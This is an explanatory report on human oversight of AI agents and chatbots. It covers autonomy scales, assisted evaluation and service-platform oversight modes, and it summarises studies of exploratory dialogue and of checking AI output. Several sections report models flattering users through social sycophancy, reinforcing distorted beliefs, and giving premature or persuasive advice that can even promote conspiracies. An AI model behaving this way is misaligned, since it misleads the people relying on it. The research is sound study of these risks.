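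A user acting as a consultant may no longer be able to take over or edit the agent's work directly, but can still pause it, comment on its document and have it redo earlier steps. For example, a user who wants no data analysis until the research questions are settled can tell the agent, which then regenerates the plan without that step. The agent also asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable.

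When the user is an approver, the agent shows its plan but doesn't invite comments on it. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need permission. The agent then contacts the user only when it needs approval or is stuck, for example because a database requires a password. It picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas an agent at the consultant level might ask what the report is for. If the user refuses, the agent offers alternatives.

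A user acting as an observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The agent chooses the datasets, writes the analysis and polishes the report, and the user can't redirect any of it. When the task is a report, stopping early loses little more than time. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though they see some justification for it in a sealed test environment, or where the material is too complex for people to follow and they would only add errors.

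On this scale, the user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent at the operator level might therefore take every instruction from a second agent, with no person involved. Anyone using the scale to judge human oversight has to check whether the user is a person.

Feng and colleagues also placed existing systems on the scale as of June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at the operator level, OpenAI's Operator at the collaborator level, Google's Gemini Deep Research at the consultant level and the coding agent Devin at the approver level. They put Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, at the observer level.

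That last placement seems to conflict with *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The disagreement is probably about definitions. *Defining AI Agents* explains that some scales measure the user's role, some the agent's role, and some how much of the work the agent can do. One scale of the last kind, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars, defines full autonomy as performing every task without oversight. An agent can run a single game without a user and still fall far short of that definition.

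### Agency and the claim that autonomy is a choice

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" loosely means whatever prompts an action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has a dozen tools but stops regularly for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

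This gives a developer two ways to make an agent safer. To protect the charity's bank account, the developer can remove the payment tool, which reduces agency, or require the treasurer's permission for each payment, which reduces autonomy. Removing the tool protects the money even if the treasurer isn't paying attention, while requiring permission only works if the treasurer reads the request.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its central argument on this distinction. If the same agent can work at all five levels, autonomy is a design decision and doesn't simply rise as models improve. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make that decision visible to others. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that agent in a particular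 environment. A new tool or a different environment would require a new certificate.

One reason they give is that safety tests often measure whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone. An agent that needs only a click on "approve" to earn money is about as dangerous as one that can earn it unaided, but it may look safer because it fails without help.

### Finding the level by experiment

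A certificate needs a way to measure autonomy, and Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The tester first chooses a pass mark, T, for a set of tasks and runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a person (or another AI agent) gives it the help that belongs to level 4, such as approvals and rejections, then moves on to advice, and continues down the scale until the agent passes. The tester works out the level from a record of the help given. If A(ℓ) is the agent's score with the help that belongs to level ℓ, the result is

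L = max{ℓ : A(ℓ) ≥ T}

or the highest level, and so the least involvement, at which the agent reaches the pass mark. Suppose T is 80%, and an agent scores 62% alone, 71% with approvals and 84% with advice. It would be at level 3. Because a full run down to level 1 takes five rounds, the tester can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

The procedure doesn't fit well with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. One agent may fail the first round because it isn't good enough to work alone, and another because its developer made it wait for permission that never came. If both pass once someone is there to give approval, both are rated level 4, although only the second developer chose that level. A better model or a lower pass mark could move the first agent up to level 5 with no change in its design.

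The method also assumes that more help raises the score. Feng and colleagues themselves describe cases where a user's involvement makes the result worse, and an agent tested on such tasks might pass alone but fail with advice. The score also depends on the quality of the help, since an economist and a novice would advise very differently on the same report. An assisted evaluation is therefore better at measuring how much help an agent needs than how much its developer decided it should ask for.

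### Where the choice runs out

A developer can easily choose to give an agent less autonomy, because almost any capable agent can be made to stop and ask. Giving it more is harder, because an agent working without a user has to be reliable enough to finish the job. If each step of a twenty-step task succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all twenty steps succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This estimate is pessimistic, since real agents can often notice a failed step and try again, but it shows why a developer can't simply select level 5.

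Other researchers connect autonomy more closely to capability. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy rises with capability. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, would allow full automation only for systems with more than 95% accuracy, though they give no data to support that figure. Both views are compatible with a weaker version of Feng's claim, in which capability sets the maximum autonomy and developers choose a level below it.

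Even the lower levels require some ability from the agent. At the operator level, it has to recognise when a decision depends on the user's preferences and leave it to the user. At the approver level, it has to work out which actions are consequential, unless the user has listed them. An agent that does this badly might ask about the report's font but switch the policy without asking.

There is less evidence about commercial pressure. The blog Kitchen Soap (2013) quotes Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens on the "left-over principle", under which designers automate every part that brings an economic benefit and leave the operator "to manage the rest". They object that improving each part separately doesn't usually produce the best whole. The developer of an insurance agent might automate the search, then the forms, then the comparison, because each saves time. The treasurer would then make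 only the final decision, without having seen any of the quotes that led to it.

Feng and colleagues see benchmarks as another pressure toward autonomy. Most benchmarks score agents on completing tasks without help, so a developer who wants a good score has little reason to build an agent that asks sensible questions.

But low autonomy can also be profitable. Wulf and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of more than 5,000 customer support workers, whose productivity rose by 15% on average when an AI system suggested replies. The workers still handled the conversations. None of this shows how often companies choose more autonomy than they think wise, but it does mean that removing the person isn't always more profitable.

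The user often can't choose how much the system does without asking, because the developer decides which controls exist. If a product's only control is an off-switch, the treasurer can't become a collaborator.

### Mistakes in software, robotics and education

How much autonomy is sensible also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Of the three fields that *Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* compares, software development has the widest range of autonomy, from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. Errors there usually stay within digital files, and developers can normally undo them. The main checks are review and testing, and some systems run tests during the exchange and use any failures to guide the model's next attempt.

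In robotics, use usually ranges from guided to delegated. A robot that misunderstands "put that down" may drop something heavy, and restoring an earlier version can't undo that. Designers therefore rely on human approval of plans, interrupt controls and safety gates, and keep the software that interprets language separate from the software that controls safety. Some engineers use a language model only to help design a robot's behaviour before anyone switches it on, which is much safer and needs far less protection than letting the model control a moving arm.

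In education, systems stay between advisory and guided execution, and the Split researchers think this reflects a principle more than a technical limit. The danger is that students, especially children, will trust the system too much or let it do their thinking. The main safeguard is teachers, along with efforts to help students judge when to trust a system. The review doesn't rate how reversible these errors are. A teacher can quickly correct a wrong answer, but it is harder to make up for a term in which a student never practised writing an argument.

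The ranges come from published studies, many of them of research prototypes, so they show what researchers have built more than what each field could tolerate. Software is also a little riskier than this picture suggests, because an error in a program can affect customers or bank accounts once the program is in use. The treasurer's agent works entirely with digital tools, but if it leaves the lunch club uninsured on the day someone slips, the charity can't undo that, just as the robot's owner can't undo the dropped load.

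*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) deals with this by scoring reversibility separately. It combines Feng's five levels with twelve risk dimensions, including the scale of possible harm and the authority to act. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high, but a high score on any dimension makes the whole system high-risk. An agent that can carry out full transactions is therefore high-risk even if the treasurer approves every payment.

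That seems right for payments, but the rule for level 5 is cruder. It would put Feng's unsupervised calculator in the highest category along with an agent that trades shares on its own. Liu and colleagues chose the most cautious method so that averaging couldn't hide a serious risk, but it also produces false alarms like this one.

### Six modes in technical services

Customer support and equipment maintenance have their own scheme, with six modes that Wulf and colleagues identified by studying service platforms from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. The modes differ mainly in what prompts a person to get involved.

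| Mode | When a person acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-augmented | Throughout, with information from the AI | Microsoft's Copilot summarises a live chat and suggests what to ask next |
| Human-in-command | Before any reply goes out | Salesforce's system drafts a reply for an employee to edit or send |
| Human-in-the-process | At a step fixed in advance | A ServiceNow workflow pauses until a manager approves a technician's visit |
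| Human-in-the-loop | When the AI's confidence is low | ServiceNow's virtual agent passes the conversation to an employee |
| Human-on-the-loop | Whenever a supervisor decides to | A Salesforce supervisor watches live chats and can transfer one to an employee |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Never | A Microsoft system predicts a machine fault, books a technician and orders the parts |

The evidence is public material from April and May 2025, much of it the vendors' own marketing and documentation. It shows what the vendors advertised, but not how well the products worked. The first two modes are also hard to separate, because Microsoft's Copilot and Salesforce's system can both draft replies for an employee to check.

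Still, Feng's levels have no equivalent of the scheme's human-on-the-loop mode, in which the AI handles the whole conversation by default but the supervisor can take over at any time. On Feng's scale, users lose powers as they become less involved, so someone who just watches can only turn the agent off. The Salesforce example suggests that developers can reduce users' involvement without taking away their powers. The treasurer's agent could run unattended and still let the treasurer take over halfway through a form.

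In human-in-the-loop mode, the system has to detect when to hand a request to a person. ServiceNow's virtual agent typically does this when its confidence in its reading of the request falls below about 60%. A technician who reports an error code will probably get an automatic answer, while one who describes "a loud grinding noise" is more likely to reach a person. If the system misreads a request with high confidence, it doesn't hand it over, and no one is alerted to the mistake.

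Wulf and colleagues recommend choosing a mode according to the complexity of the task, the risk, the system's reliability and the workload of the people involved. These criteria can conflict. They recommend human-in-command for the most dangerous work, such as instructions for operating a machine, because an employee checks every reply. But it also demands the most effort per reply, and they consider it best suited to small volumes. The scheme offers no easy solution for a company that sends out thousands of such instructions a day, other than hiring many more people to check them.

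## Exploratory dialogue: the user interprets

In an exploratory dialogue, the user's main work is to interpret the replies, because the system doesn't buy anything, send anything or hand over a finished document. The user has to check the replies alone, usually while still learning the subject, whereas a company can pay employees to check a chatbot's replies before customers see them.

### How a conversation takes shape

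The treasurer opens a chat window with only a vague worry about money. The conversation might go like this:

1. The treasurer types, "Our insurance seems expensive for what we do." The message doesn't mention what the policy covers, or what the price seems expensive compared with.
2. The reply lists ways to pay less, such as comparing quotes, accepting a higher excess and dropping cover the charity doesn't need.
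3. The treasurer picks up the last suggestion and asks, "Which cover could we drop?" The next reply describes several kinds of cover that small charities sometimes buy unnecessarily.
4. After a few more rounds the treasurer closes the window, believing that the charity is over-insured.

Steps 2 and 3 can repeat many times. The first reply turned a vague complaint into a question about cutting costs, and the treasurer accepted that framing in the follow-up. Because the software puts every earlier message back into the context, later replies build on that framing too.

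But last winter the lunch club started delivering meals in volunteers' own cars. The treasurer never mentioned this, because it seemed unrelated to the price. If the policy doesn't cover deliveries, the charity has too little insurance, and the treasurer will have reached the wrong conclusion even if every sentence the model produced was true.

### Why people explore before they can specify

In the 1960s, Robert Taylor described four levels of information need. Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani apply them to language models in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*. A visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words. A conscious need is one they recognize but can't fully express. A formalized need is one they can state clearly, and a compromised need is what they submit to a system, often simplified to suit what the system can handle.

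The treasurer's first message was somewhere between the first two levels. A formalized version might be "Does our policy cover everything the club now does, and is the price reasonable for that?" A user who can write that question is nearly ready for task assistance. Until then, it is also hard to choose which facts to include, because the deliveries seem relevant only once the question is about what the policy covers.

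Search engines mostly serve the third and fourth levels. Aliannejadi and colleagues think that conversation could help with all four, for example by suggesting related topics or accepting a partly formed question, though they call these possibilities speculative. One disadvantage they point out is that a generated reply usually gives a single answer, whereas a search engine can list results for several meanings of a query. A treasurer who searched for "charity insurance expensive" might see a page about underinsurance among the results and wonder about it. In the chat, underinsurance dropped out of consideration without anyone rejecting it.

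A clarifying question would help. According to Aliannejadi and colleagues, language models can write good ones when prompted to, but are poor at choosing when to ask.

### When the user leaves out the decisive fact

The evidence on missing facts is best in medicine, where researchers can compare a conversation's conclusion with a correct answer. Bean and colleagues (2026) ran an Oxford-led, preregistered trial in which 1,298 members of the public acted out medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in this trial identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

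The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). Sayres, Hao and colleagues note in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) that people who had a chatbot did no better than people who didn't. They attribute this to users' difficulty in supplying the necessary context.

That explanation is plausible, but the two percentages aren't enough to prove it. When tested alone, the models received a curated description of the case. The participants had to choose what to type, understand the reply and settle on a condition, and they could go wrong at any step. They were also acting, and a person who really has the pain may describe it better or may be too ill to type much.

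All three models date from 2024, so better ones might have closed some of the gap. Newer studies test the parts of the conversation that seem to go wrong, though they don't repeat the trial with members of the public. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent ChatGPT the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". ChatGPT replied at length about possible causes, home care and warning signs, and asked about major medical conditions only at the end. A patient with diabetes who had skipped an insulin dose might need urgent care, but might have stopped reading before reaching that question.

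They then wrote four cases of this kind and ran each one once on three models (OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). In nine of the twelve runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting patient. When the opening message was "chest hurt", however, all three began with emergency warnings and questions. The problem was worst when the patient's description made the symptoms sound minor. Four cases chosen as demonstrations can't show how often this happens, but the pattern fits the treasurer's conversation, since "seems expensive" is also a mild way to describe what might be a serious gap in cover.

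Telling a model to be careful doesn't fully solve this. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) put 171 questions to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and explicitly instructed them not to infer unstated facts about the patient. The average error rate was still 47.5%, and 28.1% for the best combination of model and context. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message. In one failure it describes, GPT-5.5 gave a detailed three-month plan for mild postpartum depression without mentioning that important information might be missing.

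The answer can also change when the user passes on what other people have said. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which some cases mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the odds of a changed recommendation 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a partial replication, argues that the evaluation's exam-style format caused some of the failures it measured. Studying conversations with real patients would resolve more of this uncertainty than running further exam-style tests.

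### When the model agrees too readily

A wrong belief can also start with the user. If the treasurer had typed "I'm sure we're over-insured", a sycophantic reply would have agreed and helped with the cuts. Most early research on sycophancy looked at agreement with factual claims, such as a wrong capital city. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader kind that they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A socially sycophantic reply can even disagree with the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you", which is what they would like to hear.

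To measure this, they calculated an action endorsement rate for eleven models:

endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

Across all the prompts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts contained 2,000 posts selected from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the community had decided that the poster had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

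The formula leaves out replies that didn't take an explicit side. For general requests for advice, this left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that the pattern held when they counted the excluded replies in various ways. The preprint lists the models tested: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The tests ended in August 2025, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

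The experiments on people depend less on the model, because the researchers controlled how agreeable it was. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified in some conversations, and as unreasonable and unjustified in the others.

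Participants given the agreeable model rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of being "in the right". They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval, which made a neutral version hard to build. The result is still worrying because participants were judging events that they, unlike the model, had lived through. People would probably be easier to mislead about subjects they know less well, such as insurance law.

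Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to protect people from sycophancy. In a second experiment, participants read identical advice and were told it came from either a person or an AI system. They trusted it less when they believed it came from AI, but sycophancy changed their judgment just as much. A warmer or more machine-like tone made no difference to their judgment either. Participants who considered the adviser objective were more strongly affected, and many described the agreeable model as "fair" or "honest".

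### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for it in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values.

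A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measures potential. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Distorted beliefs are the closest match to exploratory dialogue. (Many of the distorted actions involved ready-to-send messages, which are task assistance.)

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes replies that confirm a delusion or contain fabricated information. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which makes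 up about 40% of use.

Sycophantic validation was the most common cause of distorted beliefs, followed by false precision, where a reply gives exact figures or confident detail about something nobody can know. Invented facts were a fairly rare cause. In most of the conversation groups that Sharma and colleagues examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users looked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and they rarely checked the belief against anything outside the chat.

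These percentages are less exact than they look. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the person's. But on a four-level scale, a rating of "moderate" would then count as agreeing with "severe", so the true rate of severe cases could be noticeably higher or lower.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. People who click these buttons aren't a random sample, and some may be grateful for a reply that was useful as well as flattering. Still, the result agrees with the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which assigned people at random. Users' satisfaction is poor evidence that a conversation has left them better informed, and training models on it may reward the wrong behaviour.

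### Why this oversight is unusual

Most of the usual duties of oversight hardly apply in an exploratory dialogue. The treasurer has no action to approve and nothing outside the conversation to stop, and will still hold the belief after closing the window.

Users can verify a conversation, but it's hard to know what to check. Someone can check a comparison table cell by cell, whereas a conversation has dozens of loose claims, and the user's mistaken conclusion may not be among them. In the example, no reply stated that the charity was over-insured. The treasurer inferred that from a series of accurate answers to a badly chosen question, so an expert who read the whole transcript might find nothing to correct unless they also knew about the deliveries.

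To monitor a system, a user needs a fixed standard to compare it with. In exploratory dialogue, that standard is the user's own sense of what is reasonable, which the conversation is meant to change. This problem affects careful users as well as those whom automation bias has made less careful. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of those users still held it at the end. They think this figure is probably a minimum, since many people act on a belief later and never return to the chat to mention it.

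Unlike a mistaken payment, a mistaken belief usually does no damage until someone acts on it. If the treasurer talks to a broker before cancelling anything, the mistake may cause only a little embarrassment.

### When conversation helps

Conversation can also correct false beliefs, and some of the evidence is strong. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments run in the days after major attacks, one after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the other after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042). All the participants held conspiratorial views about the attack. Some talked with a model that researchers had instructed to reduce those beliefs, while the comparison groups chatted about something unrelated or read a fact sheet. Talking with the instructed model significantly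 reduced belief in both experiments. One to two months later, belief in other conspiracy theories was also lower in some analyses but not in others.

The content seems to matter more than the friendly manner. *Just the Facts* (2026) analysed what the AI wrote and what participants later said about it, and linked larger reductions in belief to factual argument more than to rapport, stories or appeals to empathy. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can respond to evidence even on subjects where they seem stubborn. Unfortunately, the method can also increase belief, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports.

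Evidence on everyday learning is weaker. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that explains parties' positions to voters mostly agreed that they had gained a better understanding of politics (median rating 5 out of 7). But people who already liked AI reported learning more, so the ratings may partly reflect their attitude to the technology. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) used a better measure. It tested people in the United States and India on political issues before and after a conversation, and recorded their knowledge separately from their confidence, because confidence can easily grow when knowledge doesn't.

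The conspiracy experiments differ from ordinary use because the researchers instructed the model to disagree with the participant. A treasurer who just starts chatting has given it no such instruction.

### Checks for the treasurer's conversation

Before opening the chat, the treasurer could write down a view in two sentences: "I think we pay too much because we've never compared quotes. I don't really know what the policy covers." Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. That research concerns single decisions, so it may not apply as well to a long conversation. The note also provides the fixed standard that monitoring requires. After the chat, the treasurer can see from the note that "we're over-insured" is a new belief and look for a fact that supports it, though in this case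 there is none.

The treasurer could also ask the model to start with questions: "Before you suggest anything, ask me what you need to know about the charity." When Hua and colleagues tried a similar instruction, the number of first replies that gave premature advice fell from nine in twelve to none. The instruction did less to bring out the decisive fact, since only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication.

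People seem to like it when a model asks them for context. Sayres and colleagues, at Google, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and with one designed to ask for context. Participants found the second more helpful and better suited to their situation. However, the two versions also had different screen layouts, and the study measured people's opinions of the answers, which, as we've seen, can be misleading.

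Asking for the case against a conclusion helps once it starts to form. "Are you sure we're over-insured?" invites reassurance, whereas "Give me the strongest case that we have too little insurance" asks the model to argue the other side. The reply might well mention new activities that the insurer doesn't know about and remind the treasurer of the deliveries. The conspiracy experiments support this indirectly, because a model instructed to argue against a belief changed people's minds. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is the sort of thing this request would bring back. But none of these experiments tested people who asked for the opposing case themselves, and a user can always skim it. Since a model can argue persuasively for something false, the treasurer should treat a strong counter-argument only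 as a reason to check.

The treasurer needs to look outside the chat, starting with the policy document. More polished replies won't settle the matter, and neither will links the treasurer doesn't open. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

An independent source isn't always a good one either. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people without a chatbot did about as badly as people with one, and Sayres and colleagues cite research that found little benefit from searching the web for a diagnosis. The treasurer would probably do better with someone who knows which questions to ask, such as an insurance broker, who interviews clients much as a doctor interviews patients. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new patients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and an interview matched the final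 diagnosis in 66 cases.

The chat can still help prepare for that call. When Hua and colleagues included their instruction, ten of twelve conversations produced a summary that the patient could read to a clinician, and none did without it. The treasurer could ask for a similar summary to read to the broker, along with a list of what the conversation assumed and what it never established. The summary may still leave out the deliveries, but a broker is likely to ask what the volunteers do.

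## Task assistance: the user checks a finished output

After the call, the broker sends three quotes, and the treasurer pastes them into a chat window and asks for a table comparing them. The treasurer can check the finished table against the quotes, so verification is much easier than it was in the conversation. It still takes time, and if checking the table takes longer than making it would have, the treasurer has saved no time.

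### From request to use

The work has five steps: specify the output, receive a draft, check it, repair it and put it to use.

The instructions for the table are also the criteria for checking it, so this time the treasurer needs to ask whether each policy covers meal deliveries in volunteers' own cars.

The draft arrives within seconds and looks finished. The treasurer compares it with the quotes and fixes any errors, either by typing over a cell or by asking for a new version. Typing is safer for small errors, because a new version can change cells that were right and has to be checked again. Once the trustees have the table, correcting an error means writing to all of them and perhaps undoing a decision.

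How long a repair takes depends on what went wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 introductory programming students who prompted a model for code and then had to fix what they received. Students got the model's code unchanged if it failed the tests, but if it passed, the researchers' software usually planted a small bug, such as a loop that ran one step too far.

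When the first reply in a session contained a planted bug, students fixed it on their next attempt about 90% of the time. When the model's code had failed without a planted bug, often because the prompt misdescribed the task, they fixed it 51% of the time. The researchers warn that this isn't a fair test of difficulty, because they planted bugs only in code that was already correct. Still, it makes sense that a slip is quicker to fix than a misunderstanding. The treasurer can correct two swapped digits in seconds, but a table that compares the wrong kind of cover has to be redone.

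These students already knew from the tests that something was wrong, so the study measures whether they could fix the bug, not whether they would have noticed it themselves.

### When delegation pays

A simple formula puts these steps together. Asking the model for the work pays when

c + v + pqr + p(1 − q)L < d

The symbols, with made-up values for the treasurer's table, are:

- c, the minutes spent writing the request and waiting: 5
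- v, the minutes spent checking: 10
- p, the probability that the draft contains an error that matters: 0.2
- q, the probability that the check finds such an error: 0.7
- r, the minutes needed to repair an error: 20
- L, the loss from an error that the check misses, converted into minutes
- d, the minutes needed to do the work reliably by hand: 60

The third term is the expected time spent on repairs, and the fourth is the expected time lost to missed errors. If a missed error wastes 100 minutes, the total is 5 + 10 + 2.8 + 6 = 23.8 minutes, well under an hour. If it wastes 2,000 minutes, the last term rises to 120 and the total to 137.8, so the treasurer should make the table by hand. The break-even loss is about 700 minutes.

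Whether to check is a separate decision. Without a check, the expected cost is just c + pL, so checking pays when

pq(L − r) > v

With a loss of 100 minutes, the left side is 11.2, so the ten-minute check is barely worth doing. With a loss of 2,000 minutes, it is about 277. If a treasurer unwisely delegates the high-stakes table, skipping the check raises the expected total time from 137.8 minutes to 405.

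These numbers are only illustrative, and q is the hardest to know. We can measure c, v and d with a clock and estimate p by carefully auditing some old drafts. But to measure q, someone other than the user has to identify the errors that the user missed. The value of q also matters a lot. With a loss of 2,000 minutes and the other values unchanged, delegation is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.9.

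Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops a closely related model in which q depends on v. If checking is like searching for something without knowing where it is, then

q = 1 − e^(−v/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The treasurer's values imply a κ of about 8.3 minutes. Under this assumption, checking the high-stakes table for 30 minutes instead of ten would raise q to 0.97 and lower the total cost to about 50 minutes, so delegation would pay after all. The catch is that the treasurer has to recognise the error on reaching it. Someone who doesn't know that a policy can have a different excess for each type of claim could stare at a single figure for an hour and see nothing wrong.

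A sufficiently reliable model would make the check unnecessary, but establishing that reliability takes a long record. With a loss of 2,000 minutes, the ten-minute check takes more time than it saves on average only when p is below about 0.7%. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, showing with 95% confidence that p is this low would take more than 400 audited tables, all correct, and the charity buys insurance only once a year.

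Checking a model's output can take a long time. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 to review a draft, according to Lijo. At that review speed, even an instant, perfect draft would make the work at most 3.7 times as fast. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would need to write their own. Delegation would then lose time even if the doctors caught every error.

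### Outputs that are cheap or expensive to check

Some outputs are much easier to check than to make. A spreadsheet can confirm a total in seconds, and a programmer with a good set of tests can run them on new code almost as quickly. In mathematics, software can verify a proof written in a formal language, however long the proof took to find. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts these cases with most of science, where AI agents have made ideas easy to generate but testing them still means growing cells or waiting for a reaction to finish.

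A summary of a report the user hasn't read is harder to check. The user can compare each sentence with the report, but finding omissions means reading the whole report, and then the summary has saved little time.

Checking a legal argument takes more work at each stage. Finding out whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who skipped this step. Someone then has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument. Finding out whether a better case supports the other side requires much of the research that the model was supposed to replace.

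Missing material is difficult for software to detect too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the reviewers together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Running several different checkers is therefore a good way to find places to look, though the study didn't count false alarms, which would add to v.

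The form of the evidence also affects how well people check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers about documents. Some had only the PDF, some also had passages retrieved from it by a search tool, and others had an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking faster, but the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The treasurer therefore has good reason to ask for an exact quote rather than the model's reasons.

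### Tests as a specification

Writing tests before there is a draft to check can help, because it makes the user decide what the request means. Suppose the treasurer wants a spreadsheet formula for how much of a claim the charity would pay itself, with an excess of £250. One test might be that a £1,000 claim costs the charity £250. A formula that always returns £250 would pass that test but fail a second one, that a £180 claim costs the charity £180. The treasurer can write that second test without understanding the formula.

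Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had a model propose such tests. An earlier paper on the method, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), had tried it only on simulated users. Their system, TiCoder, works like this:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. The model writes several versions of the code and several tests.
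3. The software runs every test on every version.
4. It shows the user the most informative test and asks whether the expected result is right.
5. It discards the versions that conflict with the user's answer.

The most informative test divides the versions most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. With five versions, a test that three pass and two fail scores 2/3, while a test that all five pass scores 0 because it can't separate them.

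Fifteen programmers tried three forms of the assistant. In each task, they had to identify the one correct piece of code among five. GPT-3.5 had written the four with bugs, and the correct one came from a public collection of programming problems. The programmers chose correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder's tests and 84% of the time when they first confirmed or rejected two proposed tests. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, they chose correctly 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without the tests. Neither form with tests took significantly longer than the one without.

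One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to write the answer put 3. Such mistakes are the method's weak point, because a wrong answer from the user makes the system throw away the correct code. The researchers had also chosen tests that would eliminate at least one bad version of the code, and a model's tests won't always be that useful.

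GPT-3.5 is out of date, and current coding tools write and run their own tests, which helps only if the tests are good. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that AI-written tests can pass yet catch fewer faults than tests written by people. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a program written entirely by AI, 8 of 105 rounds of code generation introduced errors in the tests and 4 introduced errors in the code being tested. According to research described by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers often assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. Developers who do this should at least read the tests first.

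### The treasurer's table

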